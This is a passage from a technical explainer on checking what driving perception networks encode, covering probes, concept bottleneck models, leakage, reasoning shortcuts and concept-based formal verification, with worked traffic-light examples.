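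Later work has explained part of this variation and found other sources. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance due to using *N* random comparison images falls roughly as 1/*N*, so four times as many images halve the typical spread. The share of images with positive *S* may still be unstable, because *S* can land on either side of zero for images on which the concept has no effect. They describe a practitioner who gets a share of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, results that would support opposite conclusions.

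Wenkmann and Garreau's proof holds the concept images fixed, so more random images bring the vector closer to whatever those concept images define. If every red-light image was taken at dusk, the vector settles on a mixture of redness and dusk. They cite Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who found that vectors for one concept can differ widely when they come from different image collections, and Nicolson and colleagues (2025), who found that the direction changes from layer to layer, overlaps with related concepts, and can depend on where in the image the concept appears. A probe trained on lights at the roadside may therefore fail on lights that hang above the junction.

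### What driving models encode, by concept and distance

Matched images keep a difference in lighting, such as dusk, from being mistaken for the concept being tested. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* uses the CARLA simulator to render sets of scenes that are identical except for one concept. The sets vary the presence of a pedestrian or traffic barrel, the number of each from zero to four, which of a truck's two indicators is lit, which side of the road a pedestrian walks on, and which direction a pedestrian or bicycle moves. The objects are 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 m from the camera, except in the side-of-road set, which starts at 10 m. Each class has 500 images at each distance.

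The five models all have fewer than 4 billion parameters. Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are general models, DriveFusionQA is fine-tuned for driving, and VST is trained for spatial reasoning. The researchers tested VST before and after a stage of reinforcement learning. In each model, a vision encoder processes the image, a projector converts the result into the language model's input format, and the language model produces the answer. The researchers trained separate probes for every layer and distance and tested them on a simulated town left out of the probes' training data.

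A layer holds one vector for each small patch of the image, and the researchers averaged these into a single vector. If a probe succeeds on this averaged vector, the patch vectors themselves express the concept. For concepts that involve left and right, the researchers also averaged the vectors from the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two results. If a probe succeeds only on the joined vector, the layer keeps spatial information from which later layers could compute the answer.

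The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the six model versions, in per cent, at the shortest distance.

| Concept | Guessing | Probe, end of vision encoder | Probe, end of language model | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50 | 93–100 | 95–100 | 87–100 |
| Barrel present | 50 | 94–99 | 100 | 82–100 |
| Number of pedestrians | 20 | 61–74 | 82–89 | 76–87 |
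| Number of barrels | 20 | 74–95 | 96–98 | 74–91 |
| Truck indicator, left or right | 50 | 53–58 | 89–100 | 50–100 |
| Pedestrian's side of the road | 50 | 63–74 | 98–100 | 63–100 |
| Pedestrian's direction | 50 | 56–71 | 61–67 | 45–53 |
| Bicycle's direction | 50 | 70–86 | 75–87 | 38–50 |

For results by distance, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0% and answering everything correctly scores 100%. On this scale, 90% accuracy on a question with two possible answers becomes 80%.

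An object's presence could be read almost perfectly from the later layers of the vision encoder when the object was 5 to 20 m away, but less well at 30 to 50 m. At 30 m, a barrel was harder to read than a pedestrian and covered fewer pixels (34 × 43, compared with 49 × 92). Scores partly recovered in the language model. In Ovis2.5, the score for a pedestrian at 50 m rose by 32% between the first and last language layers. Counting improved at a similar stage, and with pedestrians at 10 m, Ovis2.5's score rose from 67.6% to about 87.8% within four language layers.

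The side on which the truck's indicator was lit was almost unreadable in the averaged encoder vectors, but at short distances the score jumped from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. Probes on separate left and right averages scored about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL at 5 m, so the encoder had kept the layout. From 20 m, too little of this information remained for the language model to recover the lit side. The pedestrian's side of the road stayed readable at longer distances, probably because a pedestrian is much larger than an indicator lamp. A bicycle's direction was readable only at short range, with scores near zero from 20 m, and a pedestrian's direction was poorly readable at all distances.

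None of these sets varies the colour of a traffic light. The indicator is the closest case, because it is also a small lit lamp, and its loss at 20 m gives reason to doubt a rule that applies at 40 m. But a traffic light differs in size and brightness, and telling red from green is a different task from telling left from right, so red(light) has to be measured separately.

Simulated images have simpler textures than real ones. The researchers tested two of the concepts on real photographs of pedestrians about 5 m away. The probes trained in simulation correctly identified whether pedestrians were present in 82–98% of 168 images, depending on the model, and how many there were in 62–90% of 52 images. The researchers did not test the other concepts on real photographs.

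### Perceptual and cognitive failure

In the last two columns of the table, a perceptual failure appears as low scores for both the last-layer probe and the model's answer, while a cognitive failure appears as a high score for the probe and a low score for the answer. The choice of the last layer matters because the model then only multiplies that layer's activations by fixed weights to score each possible word, so information that is not in linear form there can't affect the answer.

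The models' errors on the pedestrian's direction are perceptual failures. Last-layer probes reach at most 67% accuracy, and the models guess. The clearest cognitive failure involves the truck's indicator. InternVL3.5 answered 50% of these questions correctly, while a probe on its last layer was right 99.9% of the time. Fine-tuning for driving did not prevent such failures. DriveFusionQA named the pedestrian's side of the road correctly 63% of the time, while the probe was right 99% of the time.

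The researchers suggest addressing perceptual failures with a better vision encoder and cognitive failures with better training of the link between vision and language. VST offers some support for the second remedy, because reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the indicator from 58% to 81%, and the probe's accuracy was already 98% before that training.

The word "cognitive" needs some caution, because part of the gap between the probe and the model reflects practice at the task. The probe has trained on 400 labelled examples of each answer, while the model has to answer without any. The wording of the question also affects accuracy. Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL were always right about the indicator when the prompt listed the possible answers. When the researchers left out that list and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right", accuracy on the same images fell to 50% for Ovis2.5 and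 52% for Qwen3-VL.

Spelling variants, which can distort a yes-or-no answer, explain some of the remaining failures. The researchers trained a second classifier on the models' scores for whole vocabularies and forced it to use only a few words. In several cases it nearly closed the gap by using variants of the right and wrong answers, but in others it found no useful words.

For a program that checks facts, cognitive failure means that a probe can be a better grounding function than a question to the same model, provided that the probe has been tested on the car's own images.

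### From activation patterns to rules

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought of. For example, engineers will not train a probe for tail lamps unless they suspect that their network brakes for them. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, a method that instead starts from a network's decision, finds the activations behind it, and then interprets them.

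They applied it to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, at the layer just before the class scores. A neuron in this layer contributes its activation times a fixed weight to each class score. For each class, NeuroLogic selects the 15 neurons with the largest average contribution. It then gives each neuron the threshold *t* that maximises

purity(*t*) = share of the class's images at or above *t* + share of all other images below *t*

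If 90% of the class's images reach the threshold and 20% of the others do, purity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Perfect separation gives 2. The neuron becomes a hidden predicate, which is true when its activation reaches *t*. NeuroLogic records every combination of true and false predicates that occurs among the class's training images and joins the combinations with "or" to form a rule such as (P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ ¬P₃) ∨ (P₁ ∧ P₃) → class, where ¬ means "not". The rules averaged 236 combinations per class. They classified 71.27% of images correctly, compared with 76.13% for ResNet50 itself.

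Each of these activations is the average of a 7 × 7 map laid over the image, and Geng and colleagues use this map to give a hidden predicate a visual meaning. They enlarge the map to the size of the image, cover the region where its values are highest, and run the network again. If the predicate turns false, that region was what made it true. A person then looks at such regions across many images and names what they have in common. Geng and colleagues would like to automate this naming with CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

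One resulting rule classifies any image with a nose, ears and legs as an English Springer, a breed of dog. Another classifies any image with tyres, a truck body and a truck head as a garbage truck. The first covers all 892 images of its class and the second 779 of 904. These counts exclude images from other classes that also satisfy the rule. Taken literally, the Springer rule is false, because every breed of dog has a nose, ears and legs. If the neurons distinguish Springers from other dogs, they respond to something more specific than these names describe.

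The naming step is also fragile because covering a region shows that it matters to the neuron, but a person still has to judge what to call it. Geng and colleagues describe predicate P₁₁₉₆ as responding to a garbage truck's surroundings, such as the road and trees, and later as responding to the truck's body. This may be a simple slip, but a reader who sees only the finished rule could not notice it.

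The same procedure could list the activations that contribute most to the car's braking and the image regions that cause them. If one of those regions was always the tail lights of the car in front, the inspector would have found a fault without guessing it first.

### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

NeuroLogic selects activations by their contribution to the decision. An ordinary probe has no such connection. Take again the network that brakes for tail lamps, and suppose that it stores two numbers, *r*, which is 1 when the light is red, and *t*, which is 1 when the tail lamps ahead are lit, and computes

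brake = 0.9*t*

A probe can read red(light) from *r* without error. Yet changing *r* from 1 to 0 has no effect on the brake.

Poorly chosen training images can hide this. If every red-light image shows a queue of cars, *r* and *t* always rise together, and the probe will probably give weight to both, such as *w* = (1, 1). A step along *w* now raises *t*, which raises the brake command, and the engineers conclude that the network responds to the red light. They can separate *r* from *t* by adding training images of red lights on empty roads and of lit tail lamps at green lights.

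Before asking whether the network uses the information a probe finds, engineers have to rule out that the probe has memorised its training images. The language-layer probes in the driving study had 4,096 inputs but only 800 training images for a concept with two possible values. A linear classifier with that many inputs can fit almost any labelling of 800 images, including a random one, so its accuracy on those images is no evidence that the activations encode the concept.

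Random labels can reveal when a probe relies on memorisation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the version used in language research, in which every word gets a random label and a probe tries to predict it. For the car, engineers could label each junction A or B at random and test the probe on further frames from the same junctions. If it scores 95% on these labels and 97% on red(light), most of its success on red(light) could come from recognising junctions where the light happened to be red.

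Testing the probe on junctions it has never seen removes this shortcut. The probe can then no longer predict the random labels, and any remaining accuracy on red(light) must come from something that junctions share. Splitting a video's frames at random into training and test sets leaves the shortcut in place, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Picking the best of 40 layers by accuracy on the test images also overstates how accurate that layer is. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) therefore selects the layer on one part of the data and measures its accuracy on a previously unused part.

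Passing these controls shows that the fact is present in the activations. To find out whether the network uses it, someone has to change the activations and watch the decision. With *u* as the concept direction scaled to length 1, there are several ways to do so:

- Removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along *u*, so that *z*′ = *z* − (*u*·*z*)*u*.
- Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction, so that *z*′ = *z* + α*u*.
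- Patching replaces activations with those from another image, such as the same junction with a green light.
- Mean replacement, the test in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), substitutes the average activation over a whole dataset, which carries no information about the particular image.

In the driving study, researchers steered the language model by adding the probes' directions to its activations, then asked for a description of the image. For object presence, the description gained or lost the object as intended and otherwise stayed accurate in 94–100% of usable cases. The rate was 77–100% for the truck's indicator. For pedestrian counts, it was 74–98% in five of the model versions, but DriveFusionQA changed its description in only 3 of 38 cases, even though probes could read the count from its activations.

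These rates are somewhat generous because the researchers tried five steering strengths per image and counted a success if any of them worked. Steering also shows only that later layers can respond when someone shifts the activations along a direction, not that they rely on that direction at its ordinary strength. A comparison with random directions of equal length would help show how specific the effect is.

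Patching stays closer to ordinary operation, because the substituted values come from a real image. Huang and Chang (2025) compared it with probing in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. This one computes the final count from a summary vector. Huang and Chang then moved activations between images with different counts and trained probes on the same layers.

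In the final layers, probes on the image patches containing objects could read the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes on these patches could read the count only weakly, yet moving one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images contained that object. Probes could read the count from the summary vector by the middle layers, but replacing the vector affected the answer only near the end of the network. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that later layers were still writing to the vector and overwrote the change.

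The study used a small network and artificial images, and examined only 20 image pairs, so the pattern of layers may not carry over to a driving model. But a single case is enough to show that a network doesn't always use the information a probe can read from it. In the car's network, a probe on the patches around the lamp could be right almost every time at a layer where the brake command no longer depends on those patches.

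Similar cautions apply to larger models. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that the middle layers of three vision-language models encoded correct answers that the models did not output, and that patching whole layers did not establish a causal link to the output. It found only one causal pathway, a single component of one model. By contrast, steering succeeded in the driving study. The results may differ partly because the tasks differ and because a steering vector can be stronger than anything the model produces by itself.

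A patch that changes nothing is also weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, because the information may be stored elsewhere. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to use the left-to-right order of coloured squares in an image. Patching only the squares did not reliably change the answer, but patching whole strips of the image did, because the order was also encoded across the background. An engineer who patches only the traffic light could wrongly conclude that the car's network doesn't use it.

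## Networks trained to state facts before they decide

A concept bottleneck network first computes a value for each fact on a fixed list, then computes its decision from those values alone. This design rules out a problem with probes, which can read a fact from a network that doesn't use that fact.

### From image to concepts to decision

Engineers begin by choosing the list, for example red(light), distance(light) < 40 m and pedestrian(road). The encoder and a scoring function *q* turn the image into a vector *ĉ* with one value between 0 and 1 for each of these concepts. The head *H* computes the decision *ŷ* from that vector:

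*ĉ* = *q*(*E*(*x*)),  *ŷ* = *H*(*ĉ*)

In an ordinary network the head receives the whole embedding, often thousands of unnamed numbers. Here it receives three.

Training takes images with two kinds of label, the right decision *y* and the true concept values *c*. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, describe three ways to use them. Joint training adjusts the whole network at once to minimise the average, over all training images, of

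loss = *L*_Y(*ŷ*, *y*) + λ *L*_C(*ĉ*, *c*)

*L*_Y penalises wrong decisions, *L*_C penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets the weight of the concept penalty. A common penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. If the car is near a red light and the network gives braking a probability of 0.95 but red(light) only 0.2, the decision penalty is 0.05 and the concept penalty is 1.61. With λ = 0 the loss is 0.05 and training leaves the wrong concept as it is, whereas with λ = 1 the loss is 1.66 and training raises the probability of red(light).

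In sequential training, engineers train the concept part first, freeze it, and then train the head on its predictions. In independent training, they train the head on the true concept labels, so its training doesn't include the mistakes the concept part will make on the road. Joint training often gives the most accurate decisions, but the concept values can stop matching the concepts they are named after.

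Labelling concepts by hand is slow. Many newer models therefore use CLIP to score how well each image matches a written phrase, as described in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026). The scores inherit CLIP's mistakes.

### Correcting a fact by hand

Because the decision depends on the concept values, a person can overwrite one and recompute the decision. Researchers call this an intervention. Suppose training has produced this head:

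brake score = 4 red + 4 near + 8 pedestrian − 6

where "near" stands for distance(light) < 40 m, and the car brakes if the score is above zero. Glare has bleached the lamp, so the network returns red = 0.1, near = 0.9 and pedestrian = 0. The score is 0.4 + 3.6 − 6 = −2, and the car drives on. A person looking at the recorded image changes red(light) from false to true, which sets its value to 1. The score becomes 4 + 3.6 − 6 = 1.6, and the car brakes.

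Nobody could correct the network's facts by hand in a vehicle moving at 50 km/h, but doing so afterwards can help diagnose a failure. If correcting one fact repairs the decision, the error was in perception. If the decision is still wrong after every fact has been corrected, the error is in the decision head or the choice of concepts.

With dozens of concepts, the order of checking matters. People usually start with the concepts with the most weight overall. Zhang, Barry and Brandao object that this ignores the current errors, and propose starting where a correction could gain the most. In the example, "red" and "near" have equal weights, but correcting "red" can add 3.6 to the score, while correcting "near" can add only 0.4.

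### Rules in place of learned weights

The weights 4, 4 and 8 came from training and only happen to match the traffic rule. A logic layer replaces them with the rule itself. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) tested two such designs in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. DeepProbLog computes with probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks compute with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

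Take the simpler rule "brake if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road", and suppose the network gives red(light) a probability of 0.7 and pedestrian(road) 0.2. A probabilistic layer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that require braking. If the two concepts are independent, these are

- red light only: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- pedestrian only: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06
- both: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

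The probability of braking is therefore 0.76. If both facts were certain, the decision would follow the rule exactly. Because the layer is an explicit formula, bounds on the concept probabilities also bound the output.

The formula also lets engineers train the network without concept labels. They supply images labelled with the right decision, and the training procedure works backwards through the rule to adjust the concept values. This saves a lot of labelling, but the decisions are then the only evidence about what each concept should mean.

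### CW-Net on a real car

In September 2026, researchers from MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, published the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in *Nature*. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net is a concept layer that fits into the middle of an existing driving planner, which turns camera and lidar data into a path. It classifies the planner's internal state into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner must use these concepts to choose the path.

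The researchers trained the network on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and also to reproduce the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), one of the senior researchers, reports in the company's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, that the network's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by under 1%.

The researchers installed it in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver and a display of the active concepts. In one test the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The researchers removed it, but the car still stopped. The display had shown a stopped vehicle ahead, where there was none. This reported fact was false, but it faithfully explained why the planner stopped and let the researchers predict the next stop.

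In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner was reacting to the cyclist. CW-Net's explanations indicated that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. After seeing this, the driver took more care around the cyclist.

These are individual cases from an experimental planner that Tomov says had known gaps. The broader evidence comes from online studies in which people without driving expertise watched situations recorded in Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved their predictions of what the car would do. This improvement is a good sign that the concepts carry useful information about the planner, but it doesn't establish that each concept value carries only the information in its name.

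### Leakage

Suppose the concept list contains red(light) but no distance. The car should brake only for red lights closer than 40 m, and half of the red lights in the training images are that close. If red(light) is 0.95 for every red light, the head has no input that separates near lights from far ones. Its best prediction is then a braking probability of 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.69 per image.

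Joint training can get around this by encoding distance in the score for red(light). Suppose the network outputs 0.95 for near red lights and 0.70 for distant ones, and the head brakes when the score is above 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the fact red(light) is still correct on every image. The concept penalty rises by about 0.15 on average, but the decision penalty can fall almost to zero, so the total loss is lower when λ = 1. With a large λ, this gap no longer reduces the total loss, but a narrower one, such as 0.95 against 0.90, still can.

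The value labelled "red" now also encodes the distance to the light. An inspector sees "red: 0.70" and no braking, and cannot tell why. If the network misses a red light 100 m away and a person corrects the value to 1, the car brakes even though the light is still far off. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists interpretability and interventions such as this correction among the things that leakage harms. Leaked information may also become unreliable when the images change.

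*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*)

which is the information that the soft values *ĉ* add about the decision *y* once the hard, true-or-false values *c* are known. In the example, knowing that the light is red leaves an even chance of braking, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the soft value removes it. If a fifth of all images show a red light and the car never brakes on the others, the leakage averages 0.2 bits per image.

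Leakage can occur without joint training, and *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a geometric reason. The concept layer projects the image data onto a space with fewer dimensions, and the projection keeps some of the data's structure regardless of what its axes are named. A head trained on the projected values can use that structure.

Using more concepts leaves more room for leakage. Bénard and colleagues cite an analysis of a CLIP-based model that used about 50 concepts for each of its ten image classes, and a recommendation to use around five. They also blame linear heads, because a weighted sum cannot represent many of the real relations between concepts and decisions, so training compensates by bringing in irrelevant concepts. Some designs also let the head use information that bypasses the concepts, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based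 Models* (2026) counts as another source of leakage.

Concept accuracy can't reveal any of this, but *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that can. The test trains two simple classifiers to predict the decision, one from the true concept labels and one from the network's concept values, using more and more of the concepts. If the network's values predict the decision better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information.

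The most direct remedy is to round every value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. In the example, 0.95 and 0.70 both become 1, which removes the information about distance. But 0.51 and 0.99 also both become 1, so the head can't treat a doubtful red light differently from a certain one. The example also needs a distance concept, because without one no head can apply the 40 m limit to rounded values.

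### Right decisions from wrong concepts

Rounding facts to true or false does not help when the rounded facts are wrong. For example, a network trained only on decisions from the rule "brake if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road" could learn to set red(light) to true for pedestrians and pedestrian(road) to true for red lights.

| Scene | True facts | Network's facts | Right decision | Network's decision |
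|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | drive | drive |
| Red light only | red | pedestrian | brake | brake |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red | brake | brake |
| Both | red, pedestrian | red, pedestrian | brake | brake |

Every decision is right, so the training loss is as low as it can be and nothing in training corrects the swap. This is a reasoning shortcut, which *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) defines as a model that fits the decisions as well as possible without recovering the true concepts.

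Swapping the two facts is one of many ways the network can make correct decisions from wrong facts. A scene with neither hazard must make both facts false, because any other pair of values would make the car brake. Each of the other three scenes can produce any of the three pairs that require braking. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to turn scenes into facts with every decision correct, but only one gets all the facts right. In another of the 27, red(light) is true whenever either hazard is present and pedestrian(road) is never true. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Here, exchanging "red" and "pedestrian" leaves the rule unchanged, so the rule provides no way to distinguish them.

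The mistake becomes visible when someone reuses the facts under another rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an emergency vehicle that may proceed through a red light if no pedestrian is on the road. With the swapped concepts, the network labels a pedestrian on the road as "red light, no pedestrian", and the vehicle drives on. A formal check that the car always stops for pedestrians is equally unreliable if it uses the network's own concept to define a pedestrian.

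Collecting more images does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) reports experiments on two small tasks, computing whether three bits contain an odd number of ones and adding two handwritten digits. The training data for each task contained every possible combination. The researchers trained three kinds of logic-based model until they had 30 near-perfect runs of each. Every run learned a shortcut on the first task, and between 83% and 100% did on the second.

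### Shortcuts on driving data

BDD-OIA is a set of dashcam images labelled with the actions that are safe (go forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and with 21 concepts that explain them. It has 16,082 training images and 4,572 test images. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* reports F1 scores, averaged over 10 runs, for DeepProbLog with and without concept labels.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
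|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| Action labels and entropy penalty | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| Action and concept labels | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| Action labels, concept labels and entropy penalty | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Concept part trained on concept labels only, then frozen | 0.648 | 0.603 |

Without concept labels, the model predicted concepts poorly but still reached its action score. For some actions, it gave the same set of facts for every scene in the training data. Adding concept labels raised the concept score by 0.21 and lowered the action score by 0.03. The action score may have dropped partly because the model stopped using a shortcut that worked on these images.

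Even the best concept score here is far from 1, partly because of faulty labels. Annotators had marked many of the concepts that permit a left turn as absent, and every version of the model learned to predict them as absent.

The researchers also tested an earlier bottleneck model that adds unnamed values to the 21 concepts. It did well on both actions (0.708) and concepts (0.621). But its decisions can depend on the unnamed values, so even accurate concepts may explain little about why it decided to stop.

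Real images of ambulances running red lights are scarce, so Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark suite, rsbench, includes SDD-OIA, a simulated counterpart to real driving images. Researchers can use SDD-OIA to generate 3D traffic scenes with chosen concepts and to test a trained model under a changed rule that lets the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency.

| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions under emergency rule |
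|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck, some concept labels | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

All five models did worse under the emergency rule, as expected if their concepts were muddled. But the CLIP network had the lowest concept score and the highest emergency score, and the bottleneck had the reverse. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the bottleneck's low action score to its linear head, which could not express the traffic rules well even in ordinary conditions. They also had to read the last two models' concepts with concept activation vectors, which add noise. Good concepts are therefore not enough for a model to handle a new rule, and how much they help can't be determined from these scores.

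rsbench also measures concept collapse, roughly the share of concept combinations that a model never predicts. DeepProbLog's collapse on SDD-OIA was 0.86, so it made do with very few combinations. This measure catches a network that reports "red" for every hazard, but a network that swaps red lights and pedestrians uses every combination and scores a perfect zero. Finding a swap takes concept labels on at least some test images.

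Another tool, countrss, counts possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model. It searches for ways to remap the concepts that still give the right label on every training example. For a rule that asks whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, it finds 24 such remappings when the data contain every combination and 192 when they contain a single example. Engineers could use this count to see whether a new rule or more varied scenes would remove the ambiguity. countrss works on every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA, the only one with real driving images.

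### Remedies and their costs

According to Bortolotti and colleagues, concept labels are the only general remedy, and they are usually expensive. But a few well-chosen labels can rule out many possibilities. In the 27-way example, labelling the facts for a scene with only a red light leaves 9 possibilities, and also labelling them for a scene with only a pedestrian leaves 3. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* applies this idea to handwritten digits, using one labelled image per digit as an anchor. Red lights vary far more than digits do, from a bright lamp at night to a faint one in the sun, so a single anchor would have to represent images that look very different.

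Training the network on more tasks supplies the missing information through further decisions. Suppose the car must also sound its horn exactly when a pedestrian is on the road. The 27 possibilities fall to 4, which no longer include the swap. The three remaining shortcuts get the red light wrong only when a pedestrian is present. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, DeepProbLog had a concept F1 of 0.00 when trained to add pairs of handwritten digits, 0.38 when trained to multiply them, and 0.998 when trained to do both. This method requires a second task that depends on the same concepts in a different way, and labels for that task's answers.

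Restricting what each concept can depend on can also remove shortcuts. If red(light) can depend only on the traffic light and pedestrian(road) only on pedestrians, the 27 possibilities shrink to the correct one. In the experiments with complete data, this kind of restriction cut the share of runs with shortcuts to zero. Applying it to digits takes only a network that processes each digit separately, but applying it to the car requires first finding the traffic light in the image, which needs a detector trained on labelled lights. The restriction failed when the training data left out most combinations. With only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, DeepProbLog's concept score stayed near zero.

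Concept labels alone did not help DeepProbLog on those 16 pairs either, nor did an entropy penalty alone, which favours using all the values of a concept equally often. Combining the labels and the penalty raised its concept score to 0.88. The penalty suits digits because they are about equally common, but on road images it would push red(light) towards being true in half of all images, whatever the actual share.

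Another approach is to accept that shortcuts may remain and try to make the model uncertain where they do. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) takes this approach, and its datasets include BDD-OIA. One way to do this is to train several networks and average their answers. Suppose one network reports "red light, no pedestrian" and another reports "pedestrian, no red light" for the same image. Each fact then has an average probability of 0.5, so the inspector can see that neither should be trusted. The probability of braking is still 1 because both networks brake. A single network that treats the concepts as independent cannot produce this combination. If it gives each fact a probability of 0.5, its probability of braking is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so training on decisions pushes it away from those uncertain values.

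The car then has to run several networks on every image, and the warning works only if they have learned different shortcuts. If they all make the same swap, their average is as confident as any one of them.

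## Checking logical rules written over extracted facts

An engineer can test a rule such as "if the light is red, brake" by running the network on 10,000 recorded images and counting the violations, but the result covers only those images. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but the solver needs the whole rule in mathematical form, including a definition of "the light is red". The language NESAL (Xie and colleagues, 2022) takes this definition from a second network. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) introduced the language Con_spec, which takes it from the embedding of the network being checked.

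### Comparing concepts in Con_spec

Con_spec has two kinds of basic statement. The statement predict(truck) is true if the network classifies the image as a truck. The strength predicate wheels > ears is true if the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in the image than "ears". Rules combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not", for example:

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

Mangal and colleagues regard such a rule as a formal explanation, because it requires the network to predict "truck" for the right reasons. A similar rule for the car would be `predict(brake) → red light > green light`.

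The strength predicate compares two scores for the same image, so it needs no threshold. But because it only compares concepts with each other, it cannot express a condition on a quantity, such as distance(light) < 40 m.

A further predicate, hasCon(wheels), states that the image contains wheels. It is true if "wheels" is stronger than every other concept on the list:

hasCon(wheels) = (wheels > ears) ∧ (wheels > wings) ∧ …

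Taken literally, this definition allows at most one concept per image, because "wheels" and "metallic" can't each be stronger than the other. One of Mangal and colleagues' examples is the rule

hasCon(metallic) ∧ hasCon(wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(ears) → predict(truck) ∨ predict(car)

Under the literal definition, the rule's left-hand side is never true, so the rule would hold for any network. In practice they compare a concept only with concepts irrelevant to the image, which avoids the problem but requires someone to list the irrelevant concepts in advance. For hasCon(red light), the list should include "green light" but not "traffic light".

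### Concept directions from captions

Con_spec gets its concept directions from CLIP, whereas training a probe for "wheels" takes images with and without wheels. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a photograph and its caption produce vectors that point in similar directions. Mangal and colleagues put the name of a concept into dozens of caption templates, such as "a photo of a metallic object". They run these captions through the text encoder and average the results into one vector *t*. They measure the strength of the concept in an image by the cosine similarity between *t* and the image's vector.

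These directions exist in CLIP's space, while the network under test has a space of its own. Earlier work by Moayeri and colleagues (2023) had found that an affine map, a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant vector, can link the two. If *z* is the network's embedding of an image, the map gives

*v* = *Mz* + *d*

Training fits *M* and *d* by minimizing the average squared distance between *v* and CLIP's own vector for the same image. It requires images but no concept labels.

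In Mangal and colleagues' case study, the map had an R² of 0.786 on test images, so it reproduced about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. The other 21% or so can matter for single images. The network under test classified one photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph correctly when given the image itself, but as a ship when given the network's embedding through the map. The mapped vector preserved the network's mistake, as a faithful reading of the network's embedding should.

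### Why the check is a linear problem

Cosine similarity divides by the length of *v*. When two concepts are compared for one image, this length appears on both sides and cancels. If the concept vectors have length 1, wheels > ears therefore means

(*t*_wheels − *t*_ears) · (*Mz* + *d*) > 0

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the numbers in *z* plus a constant, so a strength predicate is a linear probe on the network's embedding whose weights come from captions instead of labelled images.

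The encoder does not appear in this formula, so the solver can ignore it, however large it is. To check predict(truck) → wheels > ears, the solver looks for an embedding *z* that breaks the rule, which means that

- each number in *z* lies between a given lower and upper bound,
- the head scores "truck" at least as high as every other class,
- *v* = *Mz* + *d*, and
- *v* is closer to "ears" than to "wheels".

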